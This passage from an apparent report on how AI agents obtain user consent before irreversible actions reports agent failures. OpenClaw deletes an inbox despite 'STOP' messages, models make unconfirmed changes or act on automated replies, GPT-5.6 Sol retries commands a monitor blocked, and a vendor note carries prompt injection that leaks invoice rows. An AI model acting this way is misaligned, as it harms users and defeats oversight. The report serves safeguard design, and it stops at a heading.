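Codex has also had a timer on its questions. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, traces it to an optional field in the tool call that Codex uses to ask a question. The field sets how many milliseconds must pass before the program showing the question may resolve it automatically. The model that asks the question also fills in this field, so it decides how long the user has to answer. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI offered no setting to turn the timer off. Mercer suggests instructing Codex to omit the field and, as a backup, using a script to delete it before the question is shown.

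By early September, test versions of Codex no longer had to stop when asking the user a question. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes how the agent posts a question and continues with other tool calls while the user answers it, skips it or leaves it for later. A new question shows a countdown that disappears once the user opens the question. Approval prompts for individual actions remain a separate mechanism.

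Asking without waiting for an answer is a sensible way to learn about preferences. An agent that wants to know whether an old function name should keep working can do other work until the user is free. But the agent can also take the action that depends on the answer before the user replies. The Lisbon agent could look up refund terms while the traveller thinks about the date, but it would have to hold off on the cancellation, and only the model's judgment or a separate approval prompt would stop it from going ahead.

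In the worst version, the agent in Cursor, another code editor, sometimes received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when the user had skipped nothing. A user called DevinBaillie reported this in 2026 in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, and tested it by leaving eight prompts unanswered. The false message arrived after 18 minutes to more than three hours, and on an earlier occasion after 44 seconds.

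Cursor's staff reported a cause in the same thread. When the connection sat idle too long, it dropped, and the editor resolved the pending question with an empty result. The software then turned this into the sentence about skipping.

When the question timed out, Cursor sent the agent the same message it would have sent if the user had chosen to skip the question, so the agent couldn't tell the difference. Even a very cautious model might go ahead after being told that the user had seen the question and wanted it to continue. An accurate timeout message would at least have indicated that nobody had answered.

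The agent could also receive the false skip while the user was still typing an answer, which Cursor then discarded. In *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, Dillon_Evertsen describes taking a phone call with a question open. After about ten minutes, the agent started editing files, apparently following the option it had recommended. The question was still on the screen when the agent finished.

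Fixing the problem took several releases. In the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* (2026), a user reported it in a June build, and staff replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions. The user then reproduced the skip in three ways, once with an answer already selected. Staff later announced in DevinBaillie's thread that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, even if the connection drops. They chose not to add a separate message for timeouts because a skip should no longer occur without the user's involvement. Staff had already been wrong about this once, and the message would have been an easy safeguard in case they were wrong again.

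If the Lisbon agent worked like Claude Code in early July, it would ask which flight to cancel with the 3 March flight preselected, then cancel that flight a minute later while the traveller was away. If it worked like the faulty versions of Cursor, it would be told that the traveller had "skipped" the question, and would guess which flight to cancel. The traveller might then come back, choose 9 March in a panel that still seemed to accept answers, and reasonably believe that they had answered in time.

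A user can click an option without meaning to answer. Some users who replied to Thariq complained that when they clicked on the terminal window just to bring it to the front, Claude Code registered the click as choosing an option.

### Words the user never wrote

Sometimes the model itself wrote the approval that appears in the conversation. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects several examples. In one, Claude told itself that the typos in Dwyer's text were intentional, deployed the text, and then insisted that Dwyer had told it this. In another, from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a rented machine with an expensive AI chip, and attributed the instruction to the user. In a third, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

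Other people have seen Claude Code do this while it worked alone, checking on long training runs. Between checks, it wrote itself a message labelled as coming from a human and then followed it, sometimes changing how it monitored the run.

Dwyer thought at first that the harness was at fault. If it files some of the model's reasoning under the "user" role, the model will confidently attribute that reasoning to the user. Dwyer later reported that readers doubted this explanation because they had seen the same problem with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. It also seemed to happen more often when a conversation was close to the maximum length the model can handle. That could implicate either the model or the harness, since a very long conversation makes the model more prone to errors and may also lead the harness to shorten or rearrange the model's input.

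The other explanation is that the harness labels everything correctly but the model loses track of who said what. Two studies from 2026 make this quite plausible. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for signs inside models of which role they attributed a passage to. The researchers placed identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Since only the label varied, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

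The classifier gave passages of the model's private reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83 percent when there were no labels, and 85 percent when Ye and colleagues labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The model was identifying its reasoning mostly by how it sounded. Likewise, text that sounded like a user registered mainly as user text even when it was labelled as tool output.

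A model that works like this could easily mistake its own writing for the user's. "Yes, go ahead and commit" is what users say, so the model may attribute the sentence to the user even when it appears in the middle of the model's own message. This extrapolates from the study, which mostly examined text that outsiders plant in a conversation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, controlled for style by putting the same message into a conversation as the model's own, the user's or the system's, and asking the model who had written it. Only 7 of 25 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) recognised their own messages. One of the better ones, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

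Thirteen of the models, including all seven that passed, carried an internal mark that set their own messages apart. When Li and colleagues removed this mark from six of the models, those models stopped recognising their own messages. Copying the mark onto a user's message made the models more likely to claim that message as theirs. Some of the edits also changed how models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written a message, although nobody asked them who had written it. So a model can act on a mistake about who said something without stating the mistake.

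The studies show that a model can make this error even when messages are labeled correctly, and that many models are bad at telling their own messages from other people's. But neither experiment involved Claude, so they don't establish what went wrong in Dwyer's cases. The raw list of messages would usually show the cause. If an approval that nobody typed appears under the user's role, the harness inserted it. If it appears under the assistant's role, the model wrote it and then misread it. Both could also happen in the same conversation. A harness bug is preferable because a programmer can find and remove it, while developers can probably only make a model's confusion rarer.

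Whatever leads the agent to answer its own question, the effect on the traveller is much the same. The agent writes "Shall I cancel the flight on 3 March?", adds "Yes, that one", and cancels. If the traveller protests, the agent may point to that sentence as their approval. This is worse than a timeout because the traveller has to dispute an apparent record of their own consent. A harness that accepts answers only from the text box or the approval button would have blocked the cancellation.

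### What one-step notices are good for

Telling the user about an action while it happens can be useful, but the message should not count as a request for consent. *PrefIx* (2026), a paper on adapting agents to users' preferences, includes this distinction in its instructions for agents. An agent doesn't wait for a reply to a narrative message and can send it in the same step as the tool calls it describes. A message that needs an answer ends the step, and the agent may not run any of the task's tools in that step.

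A narrative message, or notice, works well when the user can stop the action partway or reverse it afterwards. If an agent announces that it's sorting 400 photos into folders by year, a user who objects can stop it after the first dozen and move those back. But an agent cancels a flight in a single call that can't be stopped partway, and the airline won't reinstate the booking, so a notice would only let the user learn of the cancellation sooner.

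Anthropic seems to draw roughly this line in Claude Code, at least for some users. *Proceed Without Asking*, a blog post by a frustrated user, quotes a system prompt instruction which says that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. It tells Claude to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or genuine changes of scope. The blogger was actually at the keyboard, and objects that Claude shouldn't skip the question just because an action can be reversed.

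The complaint about the false premise is fair. An agent shouldn't assume that nobody is there, particularly when the user would like to be consulted. But the rule about reversible actions is a reasonable default. If the agent guesses wrong, the user loses only the time it takes to undo the action, and can do that later if they're away. The rule depends on the agent being right about what is reversible.

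Notices should also be worded as statements. "I'm renaming the files now" tells the user what is happening and leaves them free to interrupt. If the agent instead sends "Shall I rename the files?" along with the call that renames them, it invites a reply that it won't wait for.

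## Previewing in one turn and acting in a later one

The rule that an agent must wait for approval before an irreversible action can be implemented in the prompt, the model's training, the server that provides the tool, or the harness. Some of these only make the agent likely to wait, while others can block the action until it is approved.

### The states of a pending action

A program can enforce the rule with a state machine, which records the state of each action that needs approval and allows only fixed changes between states. An action is *proposed* when the model emits the tool call, *previewed* when the harness shows the user what the action would do, and *awaiting reply* when the harness then stops the agent. The user's answer makes it *approved* or *refused*, and if no answer arrives before a deadline, it is *expired*. Only an approved action can become *executed*. The refused, expired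 and executed states are final, so to try again the model has to propose a new action and the harness has to show the user a new preview.

```
when the model requests an action:
    p = new record of the action        # PROPOSED
    show the preview to the user        # PREVIEWED
    p.shown = number of this event
    p.state = AWAITING_REPLY
    stop the agent

when an input arrives about p:
    if p.state is not AWAITING_REPLY:   ignore it
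    if it is not authenticated:         ignore it
    if input.number < p.shown:          ignore it
    p.reply = input
    if it approves p:   p.state = APPROVED
    else:               p.state = REFUSED

when the deadline for p passes:
    if p.state is AWAITING_REPLY:       p.state = EXPIRED

commit(p):
    require p.state is APPROVED
    require p.reply is authenticated
    require p.reply.number > p.shown
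    p.state = EXECUTED
    run the action
```

The most important lines are the requirements in "commit". An authenticated input is one the harness received through the text box or approval button in the user's own session.

The harness also numbers events as they happen so it can check their order. People often type while an agent is working. Suppose the traveller writes "yes, go ahead" in answer to an earlier question, and the message arrives just before the cancellation preview appears. The message is genuine, but it can't be agreement to a refund the traveller hasn't seen yet.

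"Commit" deliberately repeats checks that the program made when the reply arrived. It's the only place where the action can run, so a bug elsewhere in the program shouldn't be able to get around these checks. The harness also needs to check that the action it runs is the one in the preview, and it needs a way to tell which replies are approvals.

### The Lisbon cancellation, message by message

In this version of the Lisbon example, the agent guesses the wrong flight.

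| Step | What happens | State of the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user writes "Cancel my Lisbon flight". | None yet |
| 2 | The agent searches the bookings and finds flights on 3 March and 9 March. The harness runs the search immediately because it changes nothing. | None yet |
| 3 | The agent requests a cancellation of the 3 March booking, and the harness holds the request. | Proposed |
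| 4 | The harness shows the date, the €400 fare, the €120 refund and a warning that the airline won't reinstate the booking. The agent stops. | Previewed, then awaiting reply |
| 5 | The user writes "No, the one on 9 March". | Refused |
| 6 | The agent requests a cancellation of the 9 March booking, and the harness shows a new preview. | A second action, awaiting reply |
| 7 | The user presses "Approve". | Approved |
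| 8 | The harness sends the cancellation to the airline, and the agent reports the refund. | Executed |

The user can correct the wrong guess with one short message. A better agent would have asked which flight to cancel before proposing anything, but the protocol protects the user even when the agent isn't very good.

The second preview is necessary even though the user has just named the flight, because the first preview showed only the refund for 3 March and the user hadn't yet seen what they would get back for 9 March.

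### Why a token is not enough

Separate tools for previewing and committing don't make the agent wait for the user, even if the commit tool requires a token from the preview tool. The token is a long random string that the model can't guess, so it only prevents the model from skipping the preview.

The agent can still act without asking the user, because it receives the token with the preview and can copy it into a call to the commit tool on its next pass through the loop. The airline's records would then show a valid token, but the token proves only that the preview tool ran first.

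Tokens are still useful for linking a commit to a particular preview. For a token to count towards consent, the agent must not be able to use it without the user. The harness can reject the token until the user has replied, or withhold it from the model and attach it to the approval button. An agent that can read the application's password or access key may still be able to approve its own request, so the developer has to keep those out of its reach too.

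### A rule in the prompt

The easiest way to make an agent wait is to tell it to. In the blog post *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, software developer Willison (2025) quotes the instructions for Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025. The model was instructed to ask for final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, and not to ask before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart.

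*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents, uses a similar rule. Its agents work for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with a language model playing the customer. Before changing a booking, the airline's agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)". It also may not call a tool and write to the customer at the same time. An agent that followed both rules would always preview a change in one turn and make it in a later one.

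But these rules are only text, and the simulated airline's tools work whether or not the customer has agreed. The score doesn't detect a missing confirmation either, because it depends on the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could process a return without asking and still pass.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) later found that agents often break rules like these, using records from τ²-bench, the test's successor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 conversations. Of 58 conversations with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one breach of procedure. Many of these breaches were probably harmless, since writing "let me check that" while looking something up also counts as a breach.

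In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested the confirmation rule on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The simulated customers normally say yes when asked, and Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the rule with them. Sikaroudi then told the customers to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. Haiku then made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and the older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks.

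It's debatable how many of these customers hadn't consented. Someone who has just read a summary of the change and answers "just do it" has arguably agreed to it, even though the airline's policy requires the word "yes". Sikaroudi says the changes were made over the customer's objection, which is too strong for such cases.

However, "I already told you what I want" may also mean that the customer didn't read the summary. In one task, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights answered the agent's summary this way, and GPT-4.1 booked a new reservation that the customer had never asked for. Answering a second question would have taken the customer a few seconds.

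### The OpenClaw inbox

An instruction can also disappear from the prompt altogether. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on her Mac mini and gave it access to her real email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted by Willison). The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026).

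This time OpenClaw began deleting mail. Screenshots on Willison's blog show Yue trying to halt it with three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last of which was "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune reports that she lost the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she lost a huge chunk of it.

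Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the conversation still fits into the model's input. She thought her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process. That would explain why the small test inbox had caused no trouble.

The cause isn't certain, though. Windows Central also quotes Yue as saying she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed some. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This might suggest the rule had survived, but a model will easily give such a reply when its user has just mentioned the rule.

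Whatever the cause, the need for Yue's approval seems to have existed only as a sentence in the model's input. The harness could cut that sentence, or the model could ignore it. The harness should therefore store a record of approval outside the model's input. Then "commit" would fail without Yue's recorded approval, even if the whole conversation were missing from that input.

The same goes for stopping. OpenClaw evidently didn't treat Yue's messages as a command to halt. A harness can handle "stop" itself by ending the run and cancelling every pending action, without waiting for the model to process the message and stop.

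This protection works only if the harness holds every kind of call that can delete mail. The screenshots show OpenClaw running commands it had written itself, so a check on a "delete email" tool might have missed them.

### Training the model to ask

Compaction can't remove a habit the model learned in training. OpenAI trains its agents to ask before actions such as purchases and emails, and publishes test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In an addendum to one of these cards, OpenAI (2025) reported that Operator's original model asked for confirmation 92 percent of the time and its o3-based replacement did so 94 percent of the time. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) contain later figures. The table converts the GPT-5.6 card's scores, which run from 0 to 1, to percentages.

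| Test published | Model | Relevant actions in general | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | Not given |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3) | 94% | 100% |
| July 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o) | 90.8% | Not given |
| July 2025 | Operator (o3) | 92.1% | Not given |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
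| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% |

The general rate barely changed between these reports, although the models became far more capable. The test may partly explain this, since OpenAI calls the 91.0 percent an underestimate because a large share of the apparent failures were grading errors. The two Operator models also scored slightly lower in July 2025 than in May, so the tests may not be strictly comparable.

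Still, if an agent takes 20 such actions a week and asks before 93 percent of them, it takes one or two a week without asking. That may be tolerable for calendar edits, and the models do ask more reliably about money. But even a 98 percent rate for payments means that one in fifty goes out unconfirmed. People wouldn't accept this from a bank's software, which holds a payment that needs approval until someone approves it.

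OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy and also includes that policy in their instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results with and without the written policy on simulated office tasks, which OpenAI made deliberately tricky with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Including the policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model evidently needs the written policy less, but it still makes some unauthorized transactions with it.

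A model can also ask for permission and then act on a reply that didn't come from the user. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which attacking outside systems was off limits. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 percent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of these cases, its private reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Astra may have suspected that the tasks were simulated, but a harness that checked for an authenticated input would have blocked those actions regardless of what Astra believed.

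### Asking from the tool server

The next option is to put the question in the tool itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows this through elicitation. The tools run on a server, and the user's agent program connects to it as a client. In the protocol's draft specification, the server can respond to a call with a result meaning "input required", which contains a question for the client to show the user. Elicitation has two modes, according to Vercel, a web hosting company. A form in the client handles ordinary answers, and a separate web page handles sensitive ones such as passwords.

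This arrangement has advantages. The airline's server knows the refund terms, so it can write an accurate preview. Its question also applies to every agent that connects, and nothing the model writes can make the server skip it.

But the server can reach the user only through the client, and some clients don't support elicitation. The specification forbids servers from sending questions in a mode that the client doesn't support, so the server's developer has to decide what the tool should do when the server can't send a question.

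Couchbase, a database company, chose to let the tool run. Its *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* explains that an administrator can list tools that require confirmation, but that a listed tool "executes without confirmation" if the client lacks elicitation. Whether users are asked before a deletion therefore depends on which client each of them has installed, though an administrator who listed the deletion tool could reasonably believe that they will always be asked.

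The official Ruby software kit for building MCP servers has a safer default. According to Model Context Protocol, it checks whether the client supports elicitation before sending a question and raises an error if not. A tool that asks before deleting would then normally fail without deleting anything, unless its programmer had written code to catch the error and continue. Failing is clearly the better choice for irreversible actions. It annoys users of older clients, but they can switch clients or delete by hand.

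Couchbase also warns that confirmation depends on which tool the agent calls, not on what the call does. If the agent deletes documents with a database query instead of the deletion tool, the server doesn't request confirmation. To prevent this, the administrator would have to require confirmation for the query tool too, and users would then have to confirm harmless searches.

MCP's designers intended hosts, the programs that run agents, to share responsibility with servers. The November 2025 specification, quoted in Ou's *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (2026), states that "Hosts MUST obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." The specification also states that the protocol can't enforce this. A server receives only the client's answer and can't tell whether a person gave it or the client filled it in.

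### Holding the call in the harness

The harness is a better place for the final check because it runs the tool calls and receives the user's input. Several companies now provide this check as a standard feature.

One of them is Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes how a developer can require confirmation for an action. When the agent decides to take that action, Bedrock sends the details and a unique identifier to the developer's application. The application shows the details to the user and returns the user's "CONFIRM" or "DENY" to Bedrock in a separate request. If the user denies the action, it doesn't run. AWS recommends this as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads.

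Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar exchange for agents built on the company's models. The service returns the tool call marked "pending" and runs it only after the application sends "allow" along with the call's identifier. This identifier works where the token failed because the application sends it instead of the model.

As with Anthropic's kit, neither service can verify whether a person made the decision. Mistral AI says that "a user or your system" can approve a call, so the developer's application has to check for an authenticated input.

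In Anthropic's developer kit, a broad rule that allows a tool also stops the confirmation question from appearing when the agent calls that tool. Anthropic tells developers who still want to check those calls to use a hook, which is code they write that runs before the tool and can block it.

Sikaroudi's program, Concordat, goes further by leaving the tools that change bookings out of the model's list of options until the customer says yes. It also rejects any attempt to call them before then. The model made no unconfirmed changes in any run, but that's true almost by definition, because the program and the scoring used the same test for a "yes".

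The more informative result is that the restriction doesn't seem to make agents much worse at their jobs. With Haiku, the restricted agent passed 105 of 128 runs and the ordinary one passed 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the restricted agent had handed the impatient customer over to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. With GPT-4.1 and the new instructions, the restricted agent passed 22 of 50 tasks and the ordinary one passed 20. Because the model changed too, it's hard to know how much the three sentences helped.

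Concordat's test for consent is crude, as Sikaroudi admits. Any message containing "yes" unlocks the tools, including "yes, but not that one". The test also doesn't record which question the customer was answering, so a "yes" to "Would you like to hear about other flights?" would unlock them too. Keeping a separate record for each pending action avoids the second problem.

Developers can also write such requirements as general rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tracks which messages, tool results and approvals came before each action and may have influenced it. One example rule denies any protected call that has no approval. Such a rule is easy to inspect, and its result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But Palumbo and colleagues note that it works only if the monitor intercepts every protected call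 before it takes effect and has accurate information about what happened. If the harness records an automated message as an approval, the monitor will allow the call.

### Dialogs and chat messages

When a user clicks a button in a permission dialog, the same run continues without a new chat message, so one could conclude that an agent can get valid consent within a single turn.

But the click is user input, so it begins a new turn in the wide sense and passes every test in the pseudocode. If the user leaves for lunch with the dialog open, the flight is still booked when they return.

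A dialog can even be better than a chat message, because a click applies to one specific held call, while someone has to interpret a typed "ok". Chat makes it easier to ask "what would the other flight refund?" before deciding, but a dialog can offer more than yes and no. Anthropic lets developers build dialogs that let the user change the request before it runs, reject it with a reason, or give Claude a completely different instruction.

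A new chat message doesn't guarantee consent either. In Sikaroudi's experiment, the agent's unconfirmed changes often came right after a customer message. In some cases, the agent had stopped and the customer had replied with only a user ID or a choice of payment method, without approving the change.

### When nobody is there to reply

People increasingly leave agents to work overnight or on a schedule. An agent that reaches an irreversible action at 2 am can't get the user's confirmation, so the harness has to defer the action, refuse it or stop the run.

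Deferring an action means saving it until the user returns. If the prompt stays open instead, the program has to keep running while it waits. For long waits, Anthropic suggests a hook that defers the call, so that the program can shut down and later resume from the saved session. Another hook can notify the user by email, Slack or phone. Mistral AI similarly lets an application store pending calls in a database and retrieve them when the approval arrives. A late approval needs some care, because a pending refund, for example, may have changed overnight.

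Refusing the call and letting the agent continue suits jobs with plenty of other work to do, but the model may look for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model can block risky commands. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The harness should therefore refuse the alternatives too, which again requires it to cover every tool that could have the same effect.

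Stopping is best when all the remaining work depends on the user's answer, or when the agent is working somewhere sensitive. When ChatGPT agent launched in 2025, it had a "Watch Mode" for sites such as email and banking. According to OpenAI, the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the conversation.

Agents that delegate work to other agents can run into the same problem even when the user is present. Claude can start subagents to handle parts of a job, but Anthropic notes that subagents can't use Claude's tool for asking the user questions. A subagent that finds two Lisbon bookings should return both instead of picking one, so that the main agent can ask the user.

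For the Lisbon traveller, deferring is usually the right choice, because the flight can wait until morning. But if the airline cuts the refund from €120 to €60 at midnight while the traveller is asleep, all three options cost them €60. This still doesn't entitle the agent to cancel a flight it picked itself. The traveller could have avoided the loss only by telling the agent beforehand which flight to cancel and on what terms.

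## What the preview shows and what counts as a yes

Waiting for a reply protects the traveller only if the preview shows what they're approving and the harness can determine whether they approved it. If the preview shows the wrong flight, a traveller who sincerely says "yes" can lose a trip. Even with an accurate preview, people give answers like "ok, but keep the hotel", which is neither a clear yes nor a clear no.

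### Where the text of the preview comes from

When an agent proposes to cancel a flight, the model usually writes a sentence for the user and a tool call for the harness. Nothing forces the two to match. The sentence can mention 9 March while the call contains the number of the 3 March booking, and the airline receives only the call. The harness should therefore build the preview from the arguments in the pending call, not from the model's description of them.

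Users tend to believe the description. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries in an online shopping cart. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed this, although the browser showed only two in the cart.

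A description from the agent is even less useful if an attacker has taken over the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who saw one warning at the start, 8.6 percent had noticed something or weren't sure. That rose to 20.0 percent with a reminder beside every response and 25.0 percent with an alert that interrupted the work. Only 2.7 to 17.2 percent, depending on the warning, could correctly say what was wrong. The paper is inconsistent about how many people saw each warning, so the differences between warnings may not be reliable. But most people noticed nothing, whichever warning they saw, and they would probably also have believed a preview written by the compromised agent.

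The preview must show more than the call's arguments. A call to cancel a flight may contain only a booking number, which few travellers know by heart, so the harness has to look up the date, fare and refund in the airline's records and show those too.

That lookup can also mislead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name. When the search showed one reservation but reported that there were two, 23 of 36 older models went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it listed both, only 6 did. The newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second reservation and never went ahead.

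But even those models acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another. A more careful model can't help much here, because it has no reason to suspect a second match. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to the simulated shop in τ-bench. When the lookup returned that customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

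A preview based on such a search would describe one Lisbon flight accurately and leave out the other. A traveller who had forgotten the second booking would have no reason to hesitate. The search should return every match, and the preview should mention any that the user could easily confuse with the target.

### What a preview needs

Designers already have some good advice on this. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of AWS's design guidelines, asks for the exact resources that an action would affect, the likely consequences, and whether the change is permanent. Adragent's *Confirm-before-apply*, the documentation for an agent that helps run hotels, adds the old and new values side by side, along with any side effects on other systems. A preview for an irreversible action should include the following, where they apply:

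- The target, in enough detail to distinguish it from similar things. "Your Lisbon flight" isn't enough for someone who has two.
- The amount, whether that means money, files or people. In one of Cloudscape's sample messages, the agent offers to delete a storage container after first deleting "the objects in the bucket if any". There could be none, or ten years of records, and the software could easily count them.
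- The recipient of any money, message or file.
- The effect. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, points out that "clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. A preview that promises to "clean up 3,000 emails" leaves out the part that matters most.
- Whether the user can undo the action, and for how long.
- Any restriction the user has stated, in the user's own words.

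People forget the last item, the user's original request, most easily because the user already knows it. But the user may have made the request an hour ago, and a conflict is much easier to notice when the restriction is on the screen. Stating the restriction can also help software. Yang and colleagues describe an automated permission checker that approved the deletion of another user's files, then blocked the same deletion once the request included a restriction on ownership.

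Suppose the traveller wrote, "Cancel my Lisbon flight, as long as I get at least half back." A bad preview might look like this:

> I've found your Lisbon booking and I'm ready to process the cancellation. You may be eligible for a partial refund. Shall I proceed?

Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't give the date, mention the other booking or say that the cancellation is final. It also says "may be eligible" although the airline's records give the exact refund. A good preview is only slightly longer:

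> Cancel your flight to Lisbon on 3 March?
>
> - You wrote: "Cancel my Lisbon flight, as long as I get at least half back."
> - You paid €400 and will get €120 back on your card ending in 2208.
> - The airline will not reinstate the booking.
> - Your hotel and your other Lisbon flight, on 9 March, will stay booked.

The traveller can see within a few seconds that €120 is less than half of €400, and that there's another flight. A good agent would have noticed the refund problem and never proposed the cancellation, but this preview works even if the agent is careless.

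The preview doesn't need to include the agent's reasons for choosing this flight. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they skip or give up on an agent's displayed reasoning because there's too much of it. A long explanation above the refund makes the user more likely to miss the refund.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Some actions look harmless even in an accurate preview because the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

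The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to reject it, but approving it would send the auditor what the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, the user can read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can also open the recorded events behind this statement. A separate program supplies the information by recording the agent's tool calls and tracking which files came from which others, so the screen doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

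To test the design, they recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The first screen had only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence.

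| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When people saw only a short description, which is roughly what many agents show today, they approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. More information helped them tell unsafe requests from benign ones. Between the first screen and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points, while approvals of benign ones fell by only 6.

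It's less clear that the ledger's layout helps. After adjusting for the kind of task and differences between participants, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log. But the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the layout may make no difference. Each screen had only 20 users, and a larger study could settle this. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and they answered more questions about the request correctly (81.7 versus 76.7 percent).

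The ledger also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where one might have hoped it would help most. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through three others.

These figures may not carry over to everyday use. The participants were unpaid volunteers judging invented scenarios, and half of what they saw was malicious. A real user might see one bad request in a thousand and would probably be less alert. But real users may remember their own restrictions better than a stranger's.

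Hossain and colleagues also assumed that the consequence statements were correct. In a separate test, the tracking program flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and gave no clear result for the other 6. When they let the program block actions by itself, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52. If software can detect that a file breaks the user's rule, it makes more sense to block the file than to hope the user reads the preview carefully.

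### Confidence without accuracy

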